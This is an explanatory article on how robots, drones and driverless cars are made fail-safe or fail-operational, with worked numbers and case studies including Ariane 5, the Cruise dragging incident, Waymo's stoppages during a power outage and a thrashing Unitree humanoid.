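Designers of factory robots fit dedicated equipment that detects faults and stops the arm, so that a damaged arm doesn't drift or thrash about. They aim to make the arm **fail-safe**, meaning that a fault puts it in a **safe state**, in which it can do no harm. Standstill is usually the safe state for an arm bolted to the floor, but not for an aircraft or a car in fast traffic. How often a damaged arm stops therefore depends heavily on how well this equipment works.

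### From a flipped bit to standstill

In an invented example, a robot arm moves parts between two machines, its tip travelling at half a metre per second. The main processor calculates a speed for each joint, and a second processor, with its own sensors, repeats the calculation as a check. Then a bit flips in the main processor's memory and makes the speed command for the elbow far too high, so the motor starts to accelerate the arm.

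One safeguard is a **watchdog timer**, a small circuit that counts down from, say, 10 milliseconds. The control program resets the count every time it completes a cycle. If the program crashes or hangs, the count reaches zero and the circuit cuts the motor's power. If the program keeps running but sends wrong commands, the resets still arrive on time and the watchdog misses the fault. A watchdog would help with the software crashes that Jha and colleagues saw in their simulated cars, but not with the wrong commands that gave no sign of an error.

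The second processor detects this fault because its result no longer matches the first processor's. Robin Schmidt of the robot maker ABB told the trade magazine ASSEMBLY about a design in which two processors of different types, running different operating systems, check each other and stop the robot if they disagree.

The next step is to remove the motor's torque, its turning force. The motor turns only while electronic switches feed its windings with current in a rotating pattern. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety concept*, disconnecting a 24-volt supply blocks the control of these switches, so the motor can't produce torque even though the mains voltage is still present. Engineers call this safe torque off. Random damage is unlikely to restart the motor, because that would take several switches working in the right order.

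A robot arm can still be moving when its motors lose power, and gravity may pull it down. Its brakes have springs that close them, and an electromagnet holds them open while the arm works. Cutting the magnet's current lets the springs close the brakes, so a power cut or a broken brake wire also stops the arm.

Suppose that the wrong command accelerates the tip at 10 metres per second squared, that the closed brake slows it at 7, and that gravity has no effect:

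| Step | Time taken | Distance the tip travels |
|---|---|---|
| The processors disagree and cut the torque | 0.02 seconds | 1.2 cm |
| The arm coasts while the brake closes | 0.08 seconds | 5.6 cm |
| The brake brings the arm to rest | 0.10 seconds | 3.5 cm |

The arm stops after a fifth of a second and about 10 centimetres. Without the check, it would have travelled 30 centimetres in that time and would be moving at 2.5 metres per second. The arm covers more than half of its stopping distance while the brake is closing, so faster processors would make little difference.

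A brake can also wear out without anyone noticing, because the motor normally holds the arm. In *i950 with Extended Safety*, an example from the motor-drive maker Lenze, the system automatically tests the brake with 1.3 times the torque needed to hold the load still before it allows movement again.

### Three ways to stop

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them:

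- In **category 0**, the power is removed immediately.
- In **category 1**, the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, and then the power is removed.
- In **category 2**, the motors also bring the machine to a controlled stop, but the power stays on.

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes a category 0 stop as uncontrolled. Safe torque off corresponds to this category, according to SEW-Eurodrive's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* states that an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override all other functions in every mode.

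A category 1 stop is gentler and less likely to fling the part out of the gripper, but it needs a working motor and controller, either of which may have failed. *Overview of robot stopping functions*, from an ABB manual, therefore specifies category 0 for system failures, power failures and collisions. After a collision, the robot stops, then switches its motors back on and reverses a short distance to relieve the pressure on whatever it has hit.

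The slowing phase of a category 1 stop may lack protection, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* does not treat it as safety-relevant. If only a timer removes the power, a faulty drive could keep pushing the arm until the time runs out. The Lenze system with the brake test avoids this by monitoring how the motor slows down.

The brake also has to close at the right moment. Lenze's *i700 BS* switches off the brake's supply 100 milliseconds before the stopping time ends. If the motor stopped producing torque before the brake closed, a suspended load would sag, so cranes and hoists often need a separate holding brake. ABB's *Typical safety functions* combines this brake with safe torque off.

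### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 of the latest edition (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, with separate clauses on power loss, component malfunction, fault detection and stopping. Part 2 covers the robot's installation. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover a delivery robot on a pavement.

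There are three stopping functions: emergency, protective and normal. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A safeguard triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks through a light beam. A normal stop is for everyday use, such as the end of a shift, and must not release the load by accident. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by Matthias Umbreit, who sits on robot safety standards committees, adds that the normal stop should discourage people from using the emergency button for routine stops.

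The 2011 edition set a general requirement that safety-related controls meet performance level d with a category 3 design. Performance levels run from a to e, and higher levels require dangerous failures to be rarer. A safety integrity level (SIL) is a similar rating from IEC 61508. "Category 3" means that the circuit must survive any single fault, and is unrelated to the stop categories. The new edition largely drops the general requirement and gives each safety function its own default level.

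| Safety function | Intended result | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | All hazardous functions cease | Performance level c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | The hazards covered by the safeguard cease | Performance level d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | The robot moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second | Performance level d or SIL 2 |

All three functions are mandatory. The emergency stop probably has the lowest default because it is a backup for when something has already gone wrong, whereas people rely on the protective stop every time they approach the arm. Designers can depart from the defaults if they do a more thorough risk assessment. The standard puts very weak robots in a separate class, and these usually need only level b.

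According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, Part 1 required just a few safety functions in its 2011 version and requires more than 20 in its 2025 version. On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its robots meet the legal safety requirements those standards cover.

The standard still allows some dangerous failures. Brandt (2023), writing for Universal Robots in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, puts the usual limit at one per million hours, counting every part of the safety function. That limit would permit up to 400 dangerous failures a year among 100,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year.

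### Counting the failures nobody notices

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts failures of the safety equipment by their effect and by whether automatic tests detect them. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues explain this system for the oil and gas industry in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010). A dangerous failure prevents the equipment from working when it is needed, such as when a relay's contacts weld together and it can't cut the power. They define a safe failure as one that can trigger an unnecessary stop.

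The **safe failure fraction** is

(safe + dangerous detected) ÷ (safe + dangerous detected + dangerous undetected).

Suppose a robot's safety equipment has 1,000 failures per billion hours, half of them dangerous, and its diagnostic coverage is 90%. Its diagnostic tests detect 450 of the 500 dangerous failures and miss 50. Adding the 500 safe failures to the 450 detected dangerous ones gives a safe failure fraction of 950 ÷ 1,000, or 95%.

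In a year, the same fleet of 100,000 robots would run for 400 million hours and have about 200 safe failures, 180 dangerous failures that the tests detect and 20 that they miss. If every safe or detected failure stops the robot, 380 of the 400 failures end in a halt. But Hauge and colleagues point out that a detected fault may only set off an alarm, in which case the outcome depends on what the operator does.

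In each of the 20 undetected failures, the arm keeps working normally, but its safety equipment won't stop it in an emergency. If staff test each robot fully once a year, a failure stays hidden for six months on average, so about ten of the 100,000 robots lack a working stop at any given time. Somebody gets hurt only if one of those robots needs to stop in an emergency before its next test.

This equipment's dangerous failure rate is also one-twentieth of the limit of one per million hours. The number of hidden failures still matters, because it can change a lot while the safe failure fraction changes only a little. If the coverage were 80%, the fraction would fall only from 95% to 90%, but the hidden failures would double to 40 a year.

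The fraction can rise even when the equipment becomes less reliable. Another 1,000 safe failures per billion hours would raise it to 97.5% without changing the number of hidden failures. Under the first edition of IEC 61508, failures that had no effect could inflate it in the same way. Hauge and colleagues left these out of their calculation and noted that a draft of the second edition proposed to do the same.

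Schneider Electric's *Hardware Fault Tolerance (HFT) and Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)* explains that, under the standard, the highest safety integrity level that can be claimed for a system depends partly on its safe failure fraction and partly on how many hardware faults it can survive.

### False values that pass the tests

Automatic tests typically detect a lost signal, a value outside the possible range or a valve in the wrong position. They can easily miss a false but plausible value, such as the delivery robot's half-speed reading. Hauge and colleagues state that automatic tests never detect every failure.

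Manual tests can also miss faults. In one example, a technician tests a gas detector by feeding gas into a special opening. The detector responds correctly, but the test doesn't show whether dirt has blocked the main opening, where gas would enter in a real leak. Similarly, pressing the emergency button while a robot arm is idle shows that the button works, but not that the brakes can stop the arm when it is moving at full speed with a heavy load.

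The 90% coverage in the worked case is also only as accurate as the list of possible failures behind it. The maker of the air data unit on the Qantas flight had not identified the failure that sent false values to the flight computers, so no such estimate could have included it. The four classes of failure in IEC 61508 apply only to random hardware failures, so a mistake in the software would not be among the 1,000 failures, however dangerous it was. Hauge and colleagues include some design and installation errors in their failure rates because they consider this more realistic.

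### A stop command on a broken link

Even if someone notices the fault, the stop command may not reach the machine. Hauge and colleagues compare two kinds of shutdown valve. One needs hydraulic power to close, so losing that power is dangerous, while the other needs it to stay open and closes safely when it is lost. The Airspeeder drone's kill switch was like the first kind, because it had to receive a signal before it could stop the motors.

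A robot with a radio link can use the second method. The control station sends an "all clear" message at regular intervals, and the robot stops if the messages no longer arrive. The robot therefore stops if the transmitter breaks, the station's battery runs out or the robot moves out of range.

The drawback is that ordinary radio interference can stop the robot too. Suppose that a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second should receive ten messages a second, and that each has a 1% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. The designer has to choose how many messages in a row can go missing before the robot stops:

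| Missing messages before a stop | Distance travelled before the robot reacts | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 metres | 3.6 an hour |
| 3 | 0.45 metres | One every 28 hours |
| 4 | 0.6 metres | One every 2,800 hours |

If the machine waits for one more message before stopping, it travels 15 centimetres further, but false stops become about 100 times rarer. Real interference often lasts for seconds, for example when a parked van blocks the signal, so false stops would be more common than this.

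### Stops that people disable

False stops, or nuisance stops, can make a robot less safe by annoying the people who work with it. In a thought experiment, Brandt, who works for a robot maker, compares two otherwise identical robots. One stops at a force of 1 newton, about the weight of a small apple, and the other at 50 newtons. He treats both as sensitive enough to prevent injury. But a loose cable could keep stopping the first robot, and staff who are losing production may bypass its safety function.

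German surveys suggest that people often bypass safeguards on machines in general. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, about 1,000 safety experts estimated in a study published in 2006 that people had tampered with at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, temporarily or permanently. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) applies the 37% to safeguards instead of machines, which is a different measure because one machine may have several safeguards.

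A newer survey of 840 safety specialists, which ended in 2022, found tampering on more than a quarter of machines, according to EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation. This might reflect an improvement, but the two surveys asked different people, and both relied on estimates instead of inspections. They also covered many kinds of machines, so the share for robots could be quite different.

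Apart from nuisance stops, people disable safeguards because some machines offer no safe way to do setup, adjustment or fault-finding. KANBrief attributes much of the tampering to this. A technician who can see a problem only while the arm is moving has an obvious reason to tape down the switch on the safety gate. *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters* (Werner, Zilligen and colleagues, 2019) calls disconnecting the motors' energy the simplest way to prevent movement, but notes that this often isn't possible when people have to clear faults or set up a running machine. A better option for such work is a mode that limits the arm to a low speed, such as the 250 millimetres per second in ISO 10218.

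The newer survey also found a statistically significant link between managers tolerating frequent tampering and accidents resulting from it. Two-thirds of the specialists considered a clear commitment from management a particularly effective remedy.

### When both channels share a cause

A single cause can defeat both channels of a safety system, however carefully they check each other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cause can be tape over a gate switch, heat, a shared power supply or the same software mistake in both channels. Diagrams of two-channel systems show the channels in parallel, because either can do the job. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* shows the common cause in series with the pair, as a single point that can disable both.

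*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's formula for the chance that such a system won't work when someone needs it. Without repair times and small corrections, it is roughly

(λ*T*)² ÷ 3 + β × λ*T* ÷ 2,

where λ is the rate of undetected dangerous failures in each channel, *T* is the time between full tests, and β is the share of these failures that hit both channels at once.

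With the earlier figures (λ = 50 per billion hours and *T* = 4,000 hours), a single channel would be out of action 1 time in 10,000. If two channels always failed independently, both would be out of action only about 1 time in 75 million. But if 5% of failures hit both, the figure is about 1 in 200,000. The second channel then makes the system 20 times more reliable instead of 7,500 times, and almost all of the remaining risk comes from common causes.

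A third channel with majority voting doesn't solve this problem, because the common-cause term in the formula stays the same. Using different processors and software in each channel, as in the design Schmidt described, can reduce β. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical units instead.

### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. Lions chaired the official inquiry and reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996).

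The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measured its movements and the direction it was pointing. One was active, and the other ran as a standby. The active system sent its data to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software in the standby unit tried to convert a number into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The number was too large because it was related to the rocket's horizontal speed, which built up five times faster than on Ariane 4, the earlier rocket that used practically the same software. The calculation was needed only to align the unit before launch.

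The specification required a unit to report any software error of this kind and then shut down its processor. The standby unit did so, and the active unit followed about a twentieth of a second later for the same reason, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to.

The active unit was now sending diagnostic data. The main computer read this as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore off its boosters. This set off the self-destruct system, which worked as intended.

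Both units had halted, but the rocket acted wrongly because its main computer and engines were still running.

No part of the rocket had broken before it veered off course, so the accident is only indirect evidence about damage. The inquiry blamed specification and design errors, and described the result as the "switch-off of two still healthy critical units". The designers had planned for random hardware failures, where it makes sense to shut down the faulty unit and use the spare, but a software error affects every unit that runs the same program.

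The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the processor's workload, and because they believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They also tested the complete flight system with simulated versions of the units. Lions and his colleagues concluded that tests with the real units could have revealed the problem.

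The inquiry recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. This is risky because a faulty sensor's best available data may be false, as in the Qantas dives. A sensible compromise is for a damaged sensor to keep sending its estimate but mark it as unreliable. The receiving computer then needs a rule for using that estimate. On a factory arm, the rule can be to cut the power and apply the brakes, but a rocket in flight has to keep steering.

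## When stopping is itself dangerous

Cutting the power is a good rule for a factory arm, but other machines do different things when their power goes:

| Machine | What it does without power | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Its brakes close and it holds still | It may pin someone against a surface |
| Car | It coasts to a stop | It may block a lane of fast traffic |
| Walking robot | It falls over | It may land on someone |
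| Multirotor drone | It drops | It may hit someone at high speed |

Ignoring air resistance, a drone that loses power 50 metres up falls for about 3.2 seconds and hits the ground at about 31 metres per second. If it was flying forward at 10 metres per second, it lands about 32 metres further on, possibly on people who were not beneath it when the power failed.

People disagree about whether stopping counts as safe. A machine at rest has no kinetic energy, and stopping usually takes fewer working parts than any other response. But the danger can also come from the surroundings. A car stopped in a motorway lane can be hit by a lorry coming up behind it.

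### Keeping going for long enough to stop

Engineers design a machine to be **fail-operational**, or able to keep working after a fault, when stopping at once would be dangerous. For a driverless car, this usually means a second computer with its own power supply, and a second way to brake and steer. If the main computer fails, the car has to detect the failure, ignore its further commands and hand control to the backup. The simulated cars in Jha and colleagues' experiments would have needed such a backup when their driving software crashed.

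The backup can be a much simpler system because it only has to keep the car in its lane, slow it down and bring it to the roadside.

Suppose the main computer fails on a motorway and the nearest good place to stop is 2 kilometres ahead. At 20 metres per second, the backup has to work for 100 seconds. If it fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the chance that it fails in those 100 seconds is about 1 in 360,000. If the car kept driving for the rest of an eight-hour shift, the chance would be about 1 in 1,250. A car that can survive one fault should therefore still stop soon afterwards. This calculation assumes that the fault in the main computer doesn't also affect the backup. On Ariane 5, the same fault disabled both units.

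The end point of such a manoeuvre is usually called the **minimal risk condition**, a term from J3016, the document in which the engineering body SAE International defines the vocabulary of driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. J3016 defines the condition as a "stable stopped" one that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk does not have to be the lowest possible, and safety is outside the document's stated scope. A car stopped in the middle lane could meet this definition, just as one parked at the kerb could.

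### What a drone needs to get home

A drone that loses its radio link may have nothing else wrong with it, so dropping out of the air would be a needless risk. A common procedure has three steps, each of which depends on different parts of the drone. The drone hovers for a few seconds in case the link returns, flies back to its takeoff point, and lands.

To hover normally, an ordinary four-propeller drone needs all four motors, motion sensors to keep it level and a pressure sensor to hold its height. It also needs to know its position, usually from satellites. Without position data, it can stay level but drifts with the wind. A wind of 5 metres per second could carry it up to 50 metres in ten seconds.

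To fly back, the drone needs a correctly stored starting point, a clear route, a working compass and enough battery. A drone that flies at 12 metres per second covers 1.2 kilometres in 100 seconds in still air. Against a wind of 6 metres per second it takes 200 seconds, and against 10 metres per second it takes ten minutes. In the stronger wind, a drone with five minutes of battery left would do better to land where it is.

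A bad compass can turn the return into a flyaway. Suppose a simple controller always steers towards home according to the compass, and damage has rotated the compass reading by an angle θ. The drone then approaches home at

closing speed = flying speed × cos θ.

With a heading error of 60 degrees, the drone spirals inwards and takes twice as long as it should to get home. At 90 degrees it circles its home point, and with a larger error it flies away. People on the ground would see it leaving at full speed, although its software would still be carrying out the instruction to return.

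To land, the drone needs its motors, a way to measure its tilt and some measure of its height above the ground. An air pressure reading alone isn't enough, because it doesn't show a rise in the ground or a crowd that has gathered at the take-off point since the drone left.

A good procedure therefore needs a fallback for each ability the machine might lose. A drone that can't determine its position can land straight away, because a slow descent doesn't require a route. If it can't control its height either, cutting the motors over empty ground may be the least bad choice. The AAIB came to a similar view about the Airspeeder.

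### The Cruise collision of October 2023

The most serious documented case of a car moving when it should have stayed still involved Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what followed from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

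| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car gradually |
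| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the federal road safety regulator, explains why the car moved off. After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software had classified this collision as a side impact, so it made the car pull over. The recall covered 950 copies of the driving system, and Cruise stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary.

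The car also had little to gain by moving, because it was already in the lane next to the kerb. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that a location error had kept the car from recognising this.

One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The check for wheel slip ended the drag by detecting that the car was not moving properly, though it did not identify the reason. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

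Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so this was not a case of damage. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the system worked as built but was not good enough for the situation. A damaged sensor could have led to the same wrong classification and the same manoeuvre.

The law firm's report stressed that the accident would not have happened without the human driver. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true, but he notes that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The human driver's mistake also doesn't explain why the car moved again after stopping.

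A car needs little more than its brakes to stay where it is. To pull over, it also needs accurate information about its position, the layout of the road, and what is around and underneath it. That information is least reliable after a collision.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that staying in the lane leads to an injury 1 time in 10,000. Pulling over leads to one only 1 time in 100,000 if the car has understood the situation, but 1 time in 100 if it hasn't. If *p* is the chance that it has misunderstood, pulling over is safer only when

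(1 − *p*) ÷ 100,000 + *p* ÷ 100 < 1 ÷ 10,000,

which means that *p* has to be below about 0.9%. A car with a flat tyre and clear sensor readings might meet that condition. A car that has just hit something it can't identify probably doesn't.

Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for approval from Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds of the impact. The car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving.

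Cruise later acknowledged that California had suspended its driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the next morning.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

Having a driverless car ask a person before it moves works well when one car needs help, but many needed it at once on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported, based on videos on social media, that robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

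Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service in the area, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

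A queue of this kind can grow quickly. In an invented example, 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute, well above the usual ten. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue can't be larger than the fleet, but the waiting cars may be standing at the city's busiest junctions.

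Waymo's explanation is plausible, but it comes from the company whose cars blocked the roads, and it doesn't include how many cars stopped or for how long. Without those figures, the 7,000 successful crossings are hard to judge. If 1% of crossings had ended in a long wait, there would have been about 70 blockages.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut also took down mobile networks, and links the stoppages to cars losing contact with remote staff. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. Extra staff could shorten the backlog but couldn't help a car that had no signal, which needs to be able to get out of the way by itself.

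The cars in this case weren't damaged either. Stopping was hazardous because a single outside event affected so many of them at once. A tow truck can remove one stalled taxi, but hundreds of them stalled after an earthquake or during a fire could delay rescuers, which is the risk Axios describes. San Francisco had already had a milder form of the problem. Koopman writes that before the 2023 collision, Cruise and the city were in dispute over incidents in which Cruise's cars had obstructed emergency crews and congested the roads.

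Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce needless stops. But it also removes some of the human checks the company had introduced out of caution, so a car that misjudges a junction is more likely to drive into it.

In San Francisco, the Cruise car should have waited for a person, while the Waymo cars waited too long. A sensible rule can distinguish the two cases by how many cars need help at once. Collisions are rare and seldom happen to many cars in the same minute, so remote staff can review each one before the car moves. Dark traffic lights affect the whole fleet at once, so the cars have to manage most of them on their own.

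### Robots that fall over

A walking robot can't simply stop and wait for help, because it needs power to stay upright. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which presents the work of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, says that a humanoid may topple even with all its joints braked and its power off. The group advises designers to assume that it will.

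The average humanoid in the group's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour). A robot whose joints went limp would crumple and probably land more slowly, but it could still trap a child or an elderly person underneath.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting power to a walking humanoid robot in an emergency stop could cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard.

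*Built for the Real World*, by the American company Agility Robotics, says that an earlier version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, relied on a safety controller outside the robot and fell over if communication with the controller failed. Stopping when the signal disappears is a good precaution on a wheeled robot, but it made Digit fall, which could injure someone. The account is credible because the company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

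Agility moved the safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes the same feature. Cutting the power once the robot is at rest is safe only if it is in a position it can hold without power, such as a low crouch with its weight well supported. Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so the robots it has deployed work behind barriers.

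Prather and Keller describe another precaution as an illustration, not a proposed rule. When a person comes within a distance equal to the robot's height, the robot could plant both feet and stand almost motionless, posed so that any fall would be away from the person. The zone would extend further in the direction the robot was moving. Airbags or overhead supports could reduce the harm from any falls that still happened.

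According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of machines that balance actively. ISO is developing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, so experts were still commenting on the text. It covers industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that keep the public out, so it wouldn't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop.

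ISO's public summary of the draft doesn't specify how an emergency stop should work. Novanta, a company that takes part in the drafting, explains in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the standard aims to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers decide how to achieve them. Under that approach, a robot might be allowed to take two more steps and kneel after someone presses the emergency stop. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule, so the final text is unlikely before mid-2028, and the draft could still change.

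Prather and Keller point out that most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but a humanoid may have to step sideways or swing its arms to avoid falling, and those movements could hit someone. The usual ratings for safety equipment don't help much because they count dangerous failures per hour, and a robot can fall even when every part is working. Whether it regains its balance depends on the floor, its load and how hard it was pushed.

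### When movement after a fault is intended

A machine that keeps moving after a fault may be doing what its designers planned. A bystander who knows something has broken could still be alarmed to see a drone fly home without a radio link, a car cross two lanes to reach the hard shoulder, or a humanoid robot take a step before it kneels. An investigator has to compare the movement with the design documents and the machine's log to tell whether it was intended.

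The movement counts as intended if the designers specified it for the situation the machine was actually in. The Cruise car's movement was not intended in this sense, because its software carried out a manoeuvre planned for a different kind of crash. Alauda had planned the Airspeeder's response to a lost link, so that movement counts as intended, but the aircraft still climbed until its battery ran down.

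An intended movement therefore also needs a limit. For example, a car's designers could allow it 30 seconds and 300 metres to find a place to pull over, as long as its position and surroundings remain clear. If it exceeds either limit, or if its wheels slip for no known reason, it would brake and stay where it is. The time limit should also be shorter than the backup power can run the brakes and steering, or the car may lose its ability to stop while it is still looking for a place to pull over.

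## Whether learned controllers fail more erratically

Designers can limit a car to 30 seconds or 300 metres of movement after a fault because they wrote the rules for pulling over. Most of a learned controller's behaviour comes from training instead of written rules. Engineers train a neural network in a simulator or on recorded movements, adjusting its internal numbers until the results are good. Many recent humanoid robots use controllers trained this way to walk, dance and get up from the floor.

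Researchers have used learning to keep damaged robots walking. But some people expect robots with learned controllers to thrash about when something goes wrong, where an older machine would have stopped, and videos of flailing humanoids seem to support that expectation.

### A movement for every input

A neural network controller multiplies the sensor readings by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this over several layers. Except when a bit flip produces an invalid number, it turns any set of readings into motor commands, and no output means "this situation is new".

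An invented network with one input and one output shows the problem. It turns a robot's lean, in degrees, into a turning force at the ankle:

torque = 50 × tanh(0.2 × lean) newton-metres,

where tanh is a curve that rises steeply near zero and flattens out at 1. During training, the robot never leaned more than 10 degrees. A lean of 2 degrees produces 19 newton-metres and a lean of 10 degrees produces 48. If the robot is lying on its side, at 90 degrees, the network returns 50. That is a perfectly ordinary command, although no push from the ankle could lift the robot off the floor.

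Training often leaves out the situations that follow a fault. To save time, developers who train a simulated robot to walk commonly end each attempt when it falls, so the network is never trained to control a robot lying on its back. It may also never have been trained with the robot's feet off the floor for long.

A hand-written rule can have the same weakness. The delivery robot's speed controller turned a false reading of zero into full power. But an engineer can read that formula, see what it does with a zero and add a line that cuts the power. A walking network may take dozens of readings at once, and a situation can be unfamiliar only because ordinary readings occur in an unusual combination. Zero pressure under both feet is normal during a jump, and a slight lean is normal during a walk. If both last for ten seconds, the robot is probably hanging from something, but checking the range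 of each reading separately would not detect this.

Whether a learned controller acts wrongly more often, instead of halting, depends largely on whether its developers keep these checks. Suppose that out of 100 faults in a robot with a hand-written program, 60 cut the power or crash the computer, 25 trip a check that halts the robot, and 15 get past the checks and cause wrong action. If the developers replace the whole program with a network and drop the checks, the first 60 faults still halt the robot, but up to 40 can now cause wrong action. If they keep the checks and run them alongside the network, that number may stay close to 15.

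An unfamiliar input doesn't have to cause erratic behaviour. The small network above would push steadily in one direction for as long as the robot lay on its side. A robot thrashes only if its own movements keep changing the readings.

### How a balance controller starts to thrash

When a standing robot leans, its controller pushes the feet against the ground and the ground pushes back. Suppose each correction removes half the lean. A lean of 5 degrees shrinks to 2.5, then to 1.25, and the robot is soon steady.

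If the same robot hangs from a crane, its feet have nothing to push against, so its legs swing freely and each swing turns the torso the opposite way. Suppose the command that used to remove half the lean now turns the torso 2.2 times as far as needed to remove all of it. Each correction then leaves the torso leaning 1.2 times as far in the other direction, and after ten corrections a lean of 5 degrees has grown to 31. The swings stop growing only when the motors reach full strength or a limb hits something.

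The cable makes this worse by dragging on the torso whenever it swings, which the controller resists as if it were another push. When the robot is on the floor, the ground keeps the torso from turning upright, so every correction fails and the next one is just as strong. The arms and legs also strike the floor and bounce, which changes the sensor readings and therefore the next command.

As in the Qantas dives, a fixed rule produces movements that look random to a bystander. A hand-written balance controller could get into the same loop, so thrashing doesn't prove that a robot was running a neural network.

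### The H1 on its tether

In early May 2025, a video circulated of a humanoid robot flailing beside two men. Press reports identified it as an H1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?*, the H1 is 180 centimetres tall, weighs 47 kilograms and can produce 360 newton-metres of torque at a joint. That torque would produce a force of 450 newtons at the end of a 0.8-metre leg, which is close to the robot's own weight.

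The reports agree on most of what the video shows. The robot was hanging from a crane or stand when it began to thrash. Ngo (2025) writes in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?* that it knocked over equipment and forced the workers back until one of them regained control by adjusting the support. According to Boing Boing's *humanoid robot goes haywire attacks human workers* (2025), the robot stopped moving after a worker pulled the crane back and left it hanging in the air.

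Unitree had not confirmed any explanation when New Atlas published its article. The best-known theory came from the YouTube channel Chris Wabs, which suggested that the tether attached to the robot's head had upset its sense of balance, so it reacted as if it were falling. Knutsson's *Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic*, on Fox News, gives a more definite version, attributed to unnamed engineers and robotics experts, in which the balance software did not account for the tether and treated its pull as a constant fall. New Atlas also mentions the possibility that the workers ran a program that didn't execute as they expected.

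The tether theory fits the loop described above but is hard to reconcile with Boing Boing's description. If hanging was enough to make the robot thrash, it should have kept thrashing when it was lifted clear. It may have thrashed because it was only half supported, with its feet touching the floor while the cable pulled at its head. Or somebody may have switched it off just as the crane moved. The reports don't establish which explanation is right.

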